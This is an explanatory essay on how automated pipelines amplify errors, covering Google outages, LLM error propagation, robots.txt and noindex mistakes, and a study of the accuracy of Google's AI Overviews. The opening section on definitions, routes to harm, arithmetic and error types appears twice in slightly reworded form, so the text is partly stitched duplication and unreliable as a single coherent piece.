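# Error amplification in automated pipelines and the use of human calibration checkpoints

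## What does it mean for an automated pipeline to amplify an error?

An automated pipeline is a series of steps that software carries out, each using the output of the one before. An accounts department might run one that reads invoices, enters the amounts in a ledger and pays the suppliers. Search engines, stock exchanges and benefit offices run much larger ones. In some newer pipelines, a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, carries out one or more of the steps. An LLM that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task is called an LLM agent.

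A pipeline's error rate is the share of items, or of steps, that come out wrong, and it depends on the material as well as on the pipeline. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, introduced an error in 11.02% of cases when planning solutions to one set of questions and in 40.49% when planning solutions to another.

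Error amplification occurs when the harm from a mistake grows because the mistake is repeated, passed on, fed back into the pipeline or discovered late. The mistake can stay small while the harm grows. For example, a wrong telephone number can mislead more people if it appears on ten thousand pages instead of one. Some writers use the term more narrowly. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of security research, uses it only for small deviations that add up over the steps of an agent's run. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measures it as a factor, which was 17.2 for groups of agents that worked without checking each other and 4.4 where a central coordinator checked their work. The paper computes this factor from traces, the step-by-step records of each run, so it is not a count of wrong final answers. The broad sense has the advantage of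 including pipelines where the damage is large even though nothing builds up from step to step.

### Four routes to a large harm

An automated pipeline amplifies an error most directly by applying one wrong rule to many items. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes a case from Google, where both authors worked. An engineer tried to erase the disks of one rack of machines in the content delivery network, the servers that keep copies of web material close to users. A bug in the query selected every machine in the network, and the automation erased them all. Users' queries slowed down, internal traffic became congested, and staff spent two days cleaning up by hand. The podcast Coding Blocks, in what looks like a retelling of the same incident, adds that the software had found no machines left to wipe and treated the empty list as "all machines".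 Google also had a near miss with a script for disposing of retired switches. After the data it relied on changed, the script began to match every switch then carrying traffic into the data centres.

Errors can also propagate, or pass from one step to the next, which tends to make them harder to see. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) gives the example of an LLM pipeline whose first step puts a company's cost of goods at $71.2 billion instead of the true $63.1 billion. Each later step receives only the previous step's text, without source documents or confidence scores. If the next step subtracts the cost from revenue, the profit comes out $8.1 billion too low, but checking the subtraction reveals no mistake. In the paper's experiments, the chance that an error escaped rose from 24.6% at the first hand-over to 89.3% at the last. Those figures apply to numerical finance, and other fields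 would need their own.

Errors can start to propagate before a pipeline runs, in the data used to build it. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who build AI systems for health, conservation and similar fields. They found that 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", a chain of harmful later events that starts from a fault in the data. In one case, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in use when small specks of dust appeared on the images. The interviewees were recalling their own projects and were recruited partly through personal contacts, so the 92% is poor evidence of how often cascades happen in general, though it suggests they are not freak events.

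A feedback loop arises when a system's output shapes the data it later learns from or acts on. For example, a pipeline might publish a wrong opening date for a museum and, a month later, gather facts about museums from the web, where its own error now counts as a source. Loops can also form within a single run. *LLM agents security duality* warns that when an agent repeatedly reviews and revises its own work, it may entrench an early bias instead of correcting it.

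Late discovery can also amplify an error, since a fault that does little harm per day can do a great deal in a year. The time between the start of a fault and its discovery is called the time to detection. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one working LLM agent system, describes a program that ran the system's safety checks. The program looked for each check's code in a field with a particular name, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For each of these, the program ran nothing and recorded a pass. The developers discovered the fault only months later, when they broke something on purpose to test a new check and the check still passed.

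### The arithmetic of harm

A rough estimate of the harm takes one multiplication:

harm = items processed per day × error rate × days to detection × cost per error

An automated pipeline can turn a small error rate into a large number of errors because it makes so many changes. An editor who changes 40 pages of a website a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong makes one error every five days. A pipeline that changes 200,000 pages a day at the same error rate makes 1,000 errors a day, and 14,000 if nobody notices for two weeks. If each wrong page takes five minutes to fix, two weeks of errors take 14 minutes to fix for the editor and about 1,170 hours for the pipeline, which is more than half a year of full-time work for one person.

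The number of errors alone is a weak argument against automation, because the pipeline did 5,000 times as much work as one editor. It would take 5,000 such editors to change 200,000 pages a day, and together they would also make 1,000 errors a day, the same error rate per page as the pipeline.

The difference between a pipeline and human editors shows when the rule they follow is wrong. Suppose someone introduces a fault into the template that the pipeline fills in. The error rate rises from 0.5% to 100%, and the next run spoils all 200,000 pages. Five thousand editors following the same bad instruction could also spoil every page, but only if they applied it 200,000 times without any of them questioning it.

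The formula fits propagation and feedback less well. When an error passes down a chain, the finished product has a higher error rate than any single step. Each error often does more harm too, because later work builds on it. With feedback, the error rate climbs over time, so multiplying by a single rate understates the harm. If the pipeline's rate began at 0.5% and rose by a tenth of a percentage point each day, it would produce 32,200 wrong pages in two weeks, not the 14,000 the formula gives. The formula can also overstate the harm when a pipeline processes the same pages repeatedly. A template fault that runs for two weeks spoils 2.8 million pages only if the pipeline handles different pages each day. If it rewrites the same 200,000, the number of bad pages stays at 200,000, though more and more readers see them.

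Cost per error is the least reliable of the four numbers. A misspelt street name and a wrong medicine dose each count as one error, so their average cost describes neither. The cost also tends to rise with delay. *The Evolution of Automation at Google*, a chapter on how Google's engineers keep services running, treats it as common industry knowledge that a problem costs more to fix the later it is found, and the most once the system is in live use.

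### Random and systematic errors

The 1,000 scattered errors and the 200,000 spoiled pages call for different remedies because the former are random and the latter systematic. Random errors, such as a misread digit on one page and a dropped word on another, have no identifiable common cause, while systematic errors share one cause and repeat wherever it applies. The article *Noise*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, illustrates this distinction with a bathroom scale. The scale is biased if it generally reads too high, and noisy if the reading depends on where you happen to place your feet. Weighing yourself twenty times and taking the average reduces the noise but not the bias.

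A random sample gives a good estimate of the number of random errors. If 0.5% of the 200,000 pages are wrong and a person reads 2,000 of them, chosen at random, the person will find about ten errors, usually between seven and thirteen, which puts the day's total near 1,000. The sample doesn't help find the other 990, because one misread digit gives no clue to where the next one is. Someone has to check the remaining pages one by one, or the site's owner has to accept the errors.

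The error in the faulty template is visible on the first page anyone opens, and it can be repaired by correcting the template and running the pipeline again. Google presents this as an advantage of a shared automated platform, which "centralizes mistakes". Once an engineer fixes a bug in the code, it stays fixed for everybody, unlike a habit spread across a large staff. USENIX's *ACME*, a slide on the ironies of automation, is more pessimistic, noting that automation turns some operators' errors into designers' errors, which are harder to detect and fix. Taken together, I think these mean that finding the cause can be slow and difficult, but correcting each item afterwards takes little work. This assumes that the originals survive, since running the program again does not restore an erased disk.

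## What does it mean for an automated pipeline to amplify an error?

An automated pipeline is a series of steps carried out by software, in which each step uses the output of the one before. An accounts department might run one that reads invoices, enters the amounts in a ledger and pays the suppliers. Search engines, stock exchanges and benefit offices run much larger ones. In some newer pipelines, one or more steps are carried out by a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots. An LLM that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task is called an LLM agent.

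Every pipeline makes some errors. Its error rate is the share of items, or of steps, with errors, and it depends on the material as well as the pipeline. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, introduced an error in 11.02% of cases on one set of questions and 40.49% on another while doing the same task, planning the solution.

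Error amplification happens when a mistake does more harm because it is repeated, passed on, fed back into the pipeline or discovered late. The mistake itself can stay small, as when the same wrong telephone number appears on ten thousand pages. Some writers use the term more narrowly. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of security research, uses it only for small deviations that add up over the many steps of an agent's run. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measure it as a factor, which was 17.2 for groups of agents that did not check each other's work and 4.4 where a central coordinator checked it. They computed this factor from traces, the step-by-step records of each run, so it is not a count of wrong final answers. The broader definition is useful because it also covers pipelines where the damage is large even though nothing builds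 up from step to step.

### Four routes to a large harm

A pipeline amplifies an error most directly by applying one wrong rule to many items. In *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, Perot and Schulman (2018) describe a case from Google, where both worked. An engineer set out to erase the disks of one rack of machines in the content delivery network, the servers that keep copies of web material close to users. A bug in the query selected every machine in the network, and the automation erased them all. Users' queries slowed down, internal traffic jammed, and staff spent two days cleaning up by hand. The podcast Coding Blocks, in what looks like a retelling of the same incident, adds that the software had found no machines left to erase and treated the empty list as "all machines". In another case at Google, a change in the underlying data affected a script for disposing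 of retired switches. The script began to match every switch that carried outside traffic into the data centres, though by chance the switches kept working.

Errors can also propagate, or pass from one step to the next, which tends to make them harder to see. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes an LLM pipeline whose first step gives a company's cost of goods as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. Each later step receives only the previous step's text, without source documents or confidence scores. If the next step subtracts the cost from revenue, the profit comes out $8.1 billion too low, but checking the subtraction won't reveal the error because the arithmetic is correct. In the paper's experiments, the chance that an error escaped detection rose from 24.6% at the first hand-over to 89.3% at the last. Those figures apply only to numerical finance.

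Propagation can begin before the pipeline runs, in the data that its builders used. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who build AI systems for health, conservation and similar fields. Of these, 92% reported at least one "data cascade", a chain of harmful events that starts with a fault in the data. In one case, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in use when specks of dust appeared on the images. The 92% figure suggests that cascades are not freak events, but it is poor evidence of how often they happen in general, because the participants were recalling their own projects and the researchers found some of them through personal contacts.

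A feedback loop arises when a system's output shapes the data it later learns from or acts on. For example, a pipeline might publish the wrong opening date for a museum, then use its own error as a source a month later when it gathers facts about museums from the web. Loops can also form inside a single run. *LLM agents security duality* warns that when an agent repeatedly reviews and revises its own work, it may entrench an early bias instead of correcting it.

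Late discovery also amplifies an error, because a fault that does little harm per day can do a great deal in a year. The time between the start of a fault and its discovery is called the time to detection. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one working LLM agent system, describes a program that ran the system's internal checks. The program looked for each check's code in a field with a particular name, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For those checks, the program ran nothing and recorded a pass each time. This went on for months and was discovered only when a new check still passed during a sabotage test, a deliberate breakage that should have made it fail.

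### The arithmetic of harm

A rough estimate of the harm takes one multiplication:

harm = items processed per day × error rate × days to detection × cost per error

A pipeline can turn a small error rate into a large number of errors simply by processing more work. Suppose an editor changes 40 pages of a website a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong. That is 0.2 errors a day, or one every five days. A pipeline that changes 200,000 pages a day at the same error rate makes 1,000 errors a day, and 14,000 if nobody notices for two weeks. If each wrong page takes five minutes to fix, two weeks of the editor's errors take 14 minutes to fix. The pipeline's take about 1,170 hours, which is more than half a year of full-time work for one person.

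The pipeline made more errors than one editor, but it also did 5,000 times as much work. It would take 5,000 such editors to change 200,000 pages a day, and together they would also make 1,000 errors a day. The error rate per page is the same, so the number of errors alone is a weak argument against automation.

A fault in the rule itself can affect every page. If a pipeline fills in a template and somebody introduces an error into that template, the error rate rises from 0.5% to 100%, and the next run spoils all 200,000 pages. Five thousand editors following the same bad instruction could do the same damage, but only if none of them questioned it in the course of 200,000 edits.

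The formula is less accurate for propagation and feedback. An error that passes down a chain can make the finished product's error rate higher than that of any single step, and it often raises the cost per error too, because later work rests on it. With feedback, the error rate climbs over time, so multiplying by the starting rate understates the harm. If the pipeline's error rate began at 0.5% and rose by 0.1 percentage points each day, it would produce 32,200 wrong pages in two weeks, where the simple formula gives 14,000. The formula can also overstate the harm. A template fault that runs for two weeks spoils 2.8 million pages only if the pipeline handles different pages each day. If it rewrites the same 200,000 pages every day, the number of bad pages stays at 200,000, though more readers see them over time.

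Cost per error is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate. A misspelt street name and a wrong medicine dose each count as one error, so their average cost is a poor estimate for either. The cost also tends to rise with delay. *The Evolution of Automation at Google*, a chapter on how Google's engineers keep services running, treats it as common knowledge in the industry that a problem costs more to fix the later it is found, and generally the most once the system is in live use.

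### Random and systematic errors

The 1,000 scattered errors and the 200,000 spoiled pages need different remedies. Random errors, such as a misread digit on one page and a dropped word on another, have no identifiable common cause. Systematic errors share one cause and repeat wherever it applies. The article *Noise*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, makes much the same distinction using a bathroom scale. A scale that generally reads too high is biased, and one whose reading shifts with the position of your feet is noisy. Averaging twenty weighings reduces the noise but doesn't change the bias.

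A random sample gives a good estimate of the number of random errors. If 0.5% of the 200,000 pages are wrong and a person reads 2,000 of them, chosen at random, the person will find about ten errors, usually between seven and thirteen, which is enough to estimate the day's total at roughly 1,000. The sample doesn't help find the other 990, because one misread digit gives no clue to where the next one is. Someone has to check the remaining pages one by one, or the site's owner has to accept the errors.

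With the faulty template, the first page anyone opens shows the fault, and the repair consists of correcting the template and running the pipeline again. Google makes a virtue of this: a shared automated platform "centralizes mistakes", so one correction in the code reaches every later run, which is more than anyone can say of a bad habit in a large staff. USENIX's *ACME*, a slide on the ironies of automation, takes a gloomier view, in which automation turns some operators' errors into designers' errors that are harder to detect and to fix. Both can be true. Finding the cause may be slow and difficult, while the correction, once someone has found it, costs very little per item. (It also assumes that the originals survive. Running the program again does not bring back an erased disk.)

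Systematic errors that affect only a few pages are hard to catch. Suppose a rule fails only on pages with an apostrophe in the title, and there are 50 such pages. A random sample of 2,000 pages has about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a reviewer who finds one may mistake it for an isolated error. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a small real example in which a batch tool inserted the same faulty line into eight scripts. A guard designed to keep the jobs running skipped the new validation step in all eight, and every test passed. A single repair can fix all eight failures, but only if someone notices that they share a cause.

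### What automation takes away, and why it can still be more accurate

People doing manual work can catch errors without setting out to check for them. An editor who looks at the fortieth page of the day before changing it may see that the thirty-ninth was wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants, observes that operators who run a process by hand notice odd values in the variables they use for the task, though they may be no better than anyone else at noticing odd values in other variables. This incidental noticing stops once a machine takes over the task. Automatic control can also hide a failing part by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled.

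INTOSAI's *IT Controls Student Notes* (2007), training material for public auditors, lists systems that initiate, approve and record transactions by themselves as a new source of error. Since no clerk enters the payment, there is no clerk to query it, and an auditor who wants to know whether it was properly authorised may have to read the program. Wikipedia's bot policy describes a similar risk in page editing. Bots can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a malfunction may cause severe disruption, so the community holds bots to high standards before approving them.

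Google's chapter describes a failure that a pause might have prevented. Engineers had set up a very large storage cluster so that it did not use the first disk in each machine. A year later, an automated tool treated any machine with an unused first disk as having no storage set up, and therefore as safe to wipe. It wiped the whole cluster at once. Copies elsewhere saved the data. A technician going from machine to machine would probably have noticed at some point that the other disks were full.

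None of this makes the manual version safer overall. Bainbridge notes the irony that the plant's owners installed the automatic system because it could do the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to monitor it. Google points out that people who perform the same action hundreds of times don't do it the same way each time, and this inconsistency also causes errors. Speed matters too. People took 30 to 90 minutes to switch one of Google's advertising databases to a backup, while the software that replaced them did it in under 30 seconds in 95% of cases.

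Formulas also outperform people on tasks that require judgment, but by a smaller margin. Conversable Economist's *the benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (2025) cites a comparison in which, in the median study, formulas were right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%. At those rates, the formulas would make 270 wrong decisions per 1,000 patients and the clinicians 320. The blog also quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks that people who want accuracy are irrational to forgive an algorithm less readily than a person. He is right on average, but the averages don't show whether the 270 errors are scattered or all fall on one kind of patient, which matters when deciding how closely to monitor the formula.

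### Checkpoints, gates and calibration

Two kinds of check can restore some of the pauses that automation removes. An automatic gate is a check that software runs between two steps. For example, Perot and Schulman give the rule that a machine may reboot only if no virtual machines are running on it. At a human checkpoint, a person examines all or a sample of the work and can correct or stop it. *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (2025) proposes one for software repair, in which processing halts when the system's confidence falls below a threshold and a person inspects the case. AUASB's *ASA 315* (2020), an Australian auditing standard, says automated controls may work better than manual ones for large numbers of recurring transactions and for predictable errors. But *PlanCompiler* (2026), which describes a system for checking LLM workflows before they run,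 finds that such checks catch structural errors, while a well-formed plan with the wrong content needs human review, tests or a repair loop.

Both kinds of check need calibration, a word with two meanings. Reviewer calibration means testing and adjusting people's judgments against items whose right answer is known. Confidence calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In a well-calibrated system, about nine in ten of the answers marked as 90% certain are correct. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) uses the word for the process of correcting the size of the confidence signal against actual outcomes. A checkpoint like the one for software repair depends on both reviewer and confidence calibration. If the system attaches 95% confidence to its wrong answers, they never fall below the threshold and no person sees them, and if the reviewer's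 judgment is poor, the reviewer approves the errors that do arrive.

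## How do small errors spread in web search and search optimisation?

Google describes its search engine as fully automated, and it works as a pipeline with three stages. In the crawling stage, a program called Googlebot downloads pages from the web, often by following links from pages it has already visited. In the indexing stage, Google's software analyses each page's text, images and tags and stores the results in a large database called the index. When someone types a query, the software finds matching pages in the index and ranks them by hundreds of factors, such as the searcher's language and location. Google does not crawl every page it finds or index every page it crawls.

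Search optimisation means getting a site's pages through these stages and ranked high in the results. On a site with thousands of pages, software does most of this work. A content management system, the program in which staff write and publish pages, fills templates from a database, so every product page gets the same layout, headings and hidden tags. Other tools redirect old addresses to new ones, link related pages and write short descriptions for the search results. Most content management systems also create the site's file of crawling instructions automatically, according to Google's *Robots Refresher* (2025), so the site's owner may never have looked at it, even though it affects every page.

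A website's pipeline feeds a search engine's pipeline, which another company runs on its own schedule. An error can start in one and appear only in the other. For example, Googlebot finds many new articles by following links from a category page. If a template update drops those links, Googlebot may not find the articles unless the owner also submits a list of the site's pages. An editor who inspects the articles will find nothing wrong with them.

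### One line in robots.txt

A robots.txt file is a text file at the top level of a website with rules for crawlers. Crawlers must not fetch any path that starts with the characters given in a "disallow" rule. In Google's example, `/fish` covers every path that starts with those five characters. Since every path starts with a slash, `Disallow: /` covers the whole site. Deleting that one character leaves `Disallow:`, which covers no pages because crawlers ignore a rule without a path.

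Developers sometimes write the full block in robots.txt on purpose, to keep search engines away from a half-finished test copy of a site. When they copy the finished version to the live site, they may copy the block with it. Google generally keeps a copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours, so Googlebot may keep crawling the site for the rest of the day. After it stops, Google can no longer read the pages but may still list their addresses without a description. A developer who searches for the site an hour after the launch will probably see nothing wrong.

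PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, had this problem on its own website. In *robots.txt sometimes disallowing all?*, Kupershmidt (2014) told the project's mailing list that he had searched Google for one of the database's commands and found a page of the official manual at the top. The page's title was partly in Japanese, and its description was replaced by a notice that the site's robots.txt did not allow one. When he opened the file in one browser, it blocked all crawlers from the entire site, but other browsers showed him a different file. He first suspected that the site was treating browsers differently, but later pointed to a single server at one address instead. Anyone who reached the file through another server would have seen a correct version, which is a likely reason why nobody had noticed sooner.

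Google's software copes well with a broken robots.txt. It skips lines it can't interpret, and if the file doesn't exist, it crawls without restrictions. If the file exists but the server fails to deliver it, Google stops crawling for 12 hours and then uses the last good version for up to 30 days. These safeguards don't catch a mistaken `Disallow: /`, which blocks crawling of the whole site, because the line is valid and many site owners use it deliberately. Only someone who knows what the owner wanted can tell that it is a mistake. Google's *robots.txt report* shows owners the latest copy Google has fetched and any errors in it, and lets them request a new fetch in an emergency.

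### Why the damage and the recovery come late

A "noindex" tag does more harm than a robots.txt block, and usually more slowly. It is a line in a page's code, or in the header the server sends with the page, that instructs search engines to leave the page out of their results. When Googlebot next crawls the page and finds the tag, Google drops the page entirely, even if many other sites link to it. Readers of the page see no difference. According to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*, the next crawl may be months away, depending on the page's importance.

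As a simplified example, suppose a site has 200,000 pages and Googlebot visits 5,000 of them a day in a fixed order, returning to each page every 40 days. A template update then adds a noindex tag to every page. By the end of the first day, Google has dropped 5,000 pages, or 2.5% of the site, and normal changes in traffic can easily hide a loss of that size. By the tenth day, it has dropped 50,000, and the owner notices, finds the tag and removes it within the hour.

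No more pages disappear after that, but the 50,000 come back only when Googlebot visits them again, between day 40 and day 50, so the site's traffic doesn't start to recover until 30 days after the repair. An owner who doesn't know about the delay may decide that the repair failed and start changing other things. Finding the fault sooner would have reduced the number of pages lost, but each one would still have been missing for 40 days. If the owner had removed the tag after one day, only 5,000 pages would have disappeared.

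Googlebot returns to important pages more often, so a site's best-known pages would tend to disappear first and come back first. The owner can ask Google to recrawl particular pages, which is practical for a home page and a few bestsellers but not for 50,000 addresses.

The two kinds of instruction can also interfere with each other. If robots.txt blocks a page, Googlebot never reads the page's code, so it can't detect a noindex tag or its removal. An owner who corrects the template but leaves a block in robots.txt could wait indefinitely for the pages to return to search results.

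Canonical tags go wrong less predictably. Many sites have the same page at several addresses, such as one with a tracking code at the end and one without. Google groups pages with similar content and chooses one of them, the canonical page, to show in the results. Site owners can use a canonical tag to specify the page they prefer. If a developer types one page's address into the template instead of a placeholder, the tags on all 200,000 pages will list that page as the preferred version.

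Google makes the final choice of canonical page, so it can disregard a canonical tag that makes no sense, such as one on a page about refunds that points to a page about boots. Pages that resemble each other are most at risk, such as ten pages for the same boot in ten colours. Their similarity makes a wrong tag look plausible, and nine of the ten may drop out of the results.

The address itself can also contain small errors. *Expanding your site to more languages*, a blog page that reposts advice from Google, gives the example of a tag that lists `example.com/cupcake.html` without "http://" in front. Crawlers read this as a location inside the current site, so the tag points to example.com/example.com/cupcake.html, a page that almost certainly doesn't exist. A person glancing at the tag would think it was correct.

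Redirects have a similar weakness because site owners usually write them as patterns rather than one by one. A rule meant to redirect old product pages to their new addresses may also match spare parts pages. Visitors then land on the wrong page, and Googlebot follows the same redirect.

### Google's slash of 31 January 2009

A single slash also caused a fault at Google. On 31 January 2009, from about 6:30 to 7:25 a.m. Pacific time, the search engine showed the warning "This site may harm your computer" on almost every result. People who clicked anyway got an error message, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’* (2009).

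Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice president, explained what had happened the same day in a blog post that appears in The Next Web's *Google Broke Because of Human Error!?* (2009). Google kept a list of sites known to install harmful software and updated it periodically, partly by hand and partly automatically. In that morning's update, someone had entered "/" as one of the addresses. The entry covered every address on the web because, as Mayer wrote, "'/' expands to all URLs", whereas a slash on its own in a robots.txt file covers only one site.

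The on-call engineers found the cause and restored the previous version of the file. Google released such updates in stages, so the warnings appeared and disappeared at slightly different times for different users, and each user saw them for about 40 minutes, according to Mayer's post in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Labeled My Site* (2009). Since the incident lasted 55 minutes, the update must have reached everybody within about 15 minutes. The staged release therefore gave little protection, because the engineers would have had to spot the problem among the first few users and stop the release within that time.

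Recovery was much quicker than it is for a website with a stray noindex tag. Google owned both the list and the search engine, and the mistake had not removed anything from the index, so restoring one file was enough.

The harm still spread beyond Google. StopBadware, a non-profit that helped Google set the criteria for the list, had its website knocked offline for a time because millions of puzzled users tried to visit it at once, as its leader, Maxim Weinstein, explains in Softpedia's *Any link returned by search results has been flagged as being harmful*. The first version of Mayer's post also gave the impression that StopBadware had made the mistake. Google then corrected this, and Computerworld reported that the error was Google's own, but The Next Web's summary still blames a faulty update from StopBadware.

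Google promised "more robust file checks", but Mayer did not describe them. Even a simple automatic test of the new list against a dozen well-known harmless sites before release would have caught this fault, because the list would have flagged all twelve.

### Mass-produced pages

Automation can also spread errors in the text that visitors read. Suppose a shop generates 8,000 product pages from a supplier's spreadsheet that gives weights in pounds, but the page template labels them "kg". Every weight on the site is too high by a factor of 2.2. With an ordinary template, this is easy to fix because the wrong numbers are all in the same place on each page.

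Text from an LLM is harder to repair. The model may have written that one tent is "too heavy for a long hike" and that another "needs two people to carry it". Both errors come from the same wrong unit, but the phrases share no words, so search-and-replace won't find them. The shop has to regenerate all 8,000 descriptions or have someone read them. In 2023, the technology news site CNET had to correct a number of personal finance articles written with an AI tool, although its editors were supposed to have checked them before publication.

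Google does not forbid automated text. Sullivan and Nelson (2023), writing for Google's search quality team, said that appropriate use of AI or automation was within the rules, provided its main purpose was not to manipulate rankings. In March 2024 Google replaced its rule against using "automatically-generated content" for such manipulation with a policy on "scaled content abuse", which applies to large numbers of unoriginal pages whether software, people or both wrote them. One reason, according to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), was that it had become difficult to tell whether low-quality text came purely from a machine.

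Google's current policy defines scaled content abuse as producing many pages mainly to influence rankings rather than to help readers. Its examples include using generative AI to make many pages that add no value, automatically rewording or translating other sites' text, and making pages that contain search keywords but make little sense to a reader. Google tells site owners who host such pages to exclude them from search, which often means deliberately adding the noindex tag. Its guidance on generative AI also refers site owners to the handbook for its search quality raters, who score samples of results.

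Google detects violations mostly with software. In some cases, a human reviewer examines the site and can impose a "manual action", which lowers the site's ranking or removes it from the results. Google notifies the owner, who can ask Google to reconsider. Practical Ecommerce reported that, in the month the policy came out, Google widely issued manual penalties to sites with a lot of AI-generated and low-grade text.

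This enforcement does little for accuracy. The policy is about why pages were made and whether they help anyone, so it hardly fits the shop with the wrong weights, which is trying to help its customers. A penalty also makes a page harder to find through Google without correcting it, so anyone who reaches the page another way still reads the error.

Poor pages can also affect other pages on the same site. Google generally presumes that a page, including a new one, matches the overall quality of the other pages on its domain. Thousands of weak pages could therefore lower the standing of good ones on the same site, and a weak page on a respected site may at first be rated more highly than it deserves. The effect is probably limited, because Google says that it ranks mainly page by page, with some site-wide signals.

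### One page, one answer

Since 2024, Google has placed AI Overviews, summaries written by its Gemini models, above the links for many searches. A false statement on one obscure page used to appear alongside nine other results, but now the model can repeat it in the summary as the answer.

Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, tested this with a blog post about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, in which he claimed to have won an invented championship in South Dakota. A day later, Google's answer to a search on the subject put him first and cited his victory, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of an April 2026 New York Times article. Google replied that most such examples were searches nobody would really make, and Germain did choose a subject with no competing pages. The example shows that one page can be enough to put a false claim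 in Google's answer when no other page contradicts it. Google has since extended its spam policies, including the one on scaled content, to AI Overviews, PPC Land reported.

The same article contains the best-known attempt to measure how often the overviews are wrong. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to run 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test set of short factual questions, each with a single answer that does not change over time. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February. More than half of the correct answers in February contained something that the linked pages did not fully support.

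Some of the errors began in the sources. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook post that gave no date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Other errors began in the model. Google found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction. Correcting Wikipedia might have helped with the Marley question, but there was no page to correct for the question about Yo-Yo Ma.

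Oumi's method was itself an automated pipeline, which the company describes in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026). A program typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview, converted the image to text and downloaded the passages the overview cited. An OpenAI model then compared the answer with the answer key, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, compared each claim with the cited passages. Errors could spread here too. If the software misread a 6 as an 8 in a screenshot, the next step would mark a correct year as wrong.

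The usable sample was also smaller than the headlines suggested. Oumi left out any overview whose citations did not lead to a specific passage that its software could find, so its detailed results for February cover 1,609 of the 4,326 questions, or 37%. In a sample of that size, random variation would move a result of 91% by only one or two points. Selection is a bigger concern, because overviews with traceable citations may be more or less accurate than the rest.

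Of the 1,609 overviews, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but had at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong. An unsupported claim can still be true but missing from the cited passage, and Oumi could not see everything that Google had given the model to read. Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked, so an overview counted as correct could still contain other errors. In an example from Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, Google gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date. That overview counts as correct if the question was about his age.

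The press also reported that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. According to Webb, these percentages come from only 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews in both months, and they are shares of all 158 answers, including the wrong ones. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The trend is the same and the difference is small, but several outlets repeated the figures with the wrong description.

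### From 9% to billions

At Google's scale, an error rate of 9% produces very large numbers, and news outlets arrived at very different ones. TechSpot wrote of more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, arrived at 225 billion a year. Both started from the same study and from the same figure of 5 trillion Google searches a year, and both used a multiplication that anyone can repeat:

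wrong answers = searches × share that show an overview × share of overviews that are wrong

TechSpot assumed that 10% of answers are wrong and counted every search as if it showed an overview. With five trillion searches a year, that gives 500 billion wrong answers a year, or about 57 million an hour. Chandler assumed that 9% of answers are wrong and that half of all searches show an overview, which gives 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour. TechSpot's total is 2.2 times as large as Chandler's. The overview share accounts for a factor of 2, and rounding 9% up to 10% accounts for a factor of 1.1.

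The last two rows of this table use invented values, to show how far the result moves.

| Calculation | Searches with an overview | Overviews that are wrong | Wrong answers per year | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | 100% | 10% | 500 billion | 57 million |
| Chandler | 50% | 9% | 225 billion | 26 million |
| Fewer overviews | 20% | 9% | 90 billion | 10 million |
| Fewer errors | 50% | 3% | 75 billion | 9 million |

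Ortiz (2026) points out in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that not every search triggers an overview, so TechSpot's assumption of 100% is certainly too high. Chandler's 50% is only an assumption. Oumi's study can't supply the real percentage, because when no overview appeared, its program waited a minute and searched again, up to several times, whereas a person would normally have searched once.

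The error rate is just as uncertain, because it comes from SimpleQA questions and the calculation applies it to all Google searches. Many searches don't ask for a fact, such as when someone types their bank's name to find its website. The totals also count an error every time it is shown, so if a million people ask the same question and get the same wrong year, that one error is counted a million times. Like any simple count of errors, the totals don't measure the harm the errors cause.

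It seems safe to say that Google shows millions of wrong answers an hour. Even the lowest row of the table comes to 9 million, and the figure would drop below one million only if the overview share and the error rate were both much lower still. A more exact estimate would need numbers that nobody outside Google has.

### Google's objections and the missing comparison

Google told The New York Times that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA's answer key contains errors, that the questions are unlike what people search for, and that Oumi used one AI system to grade another.

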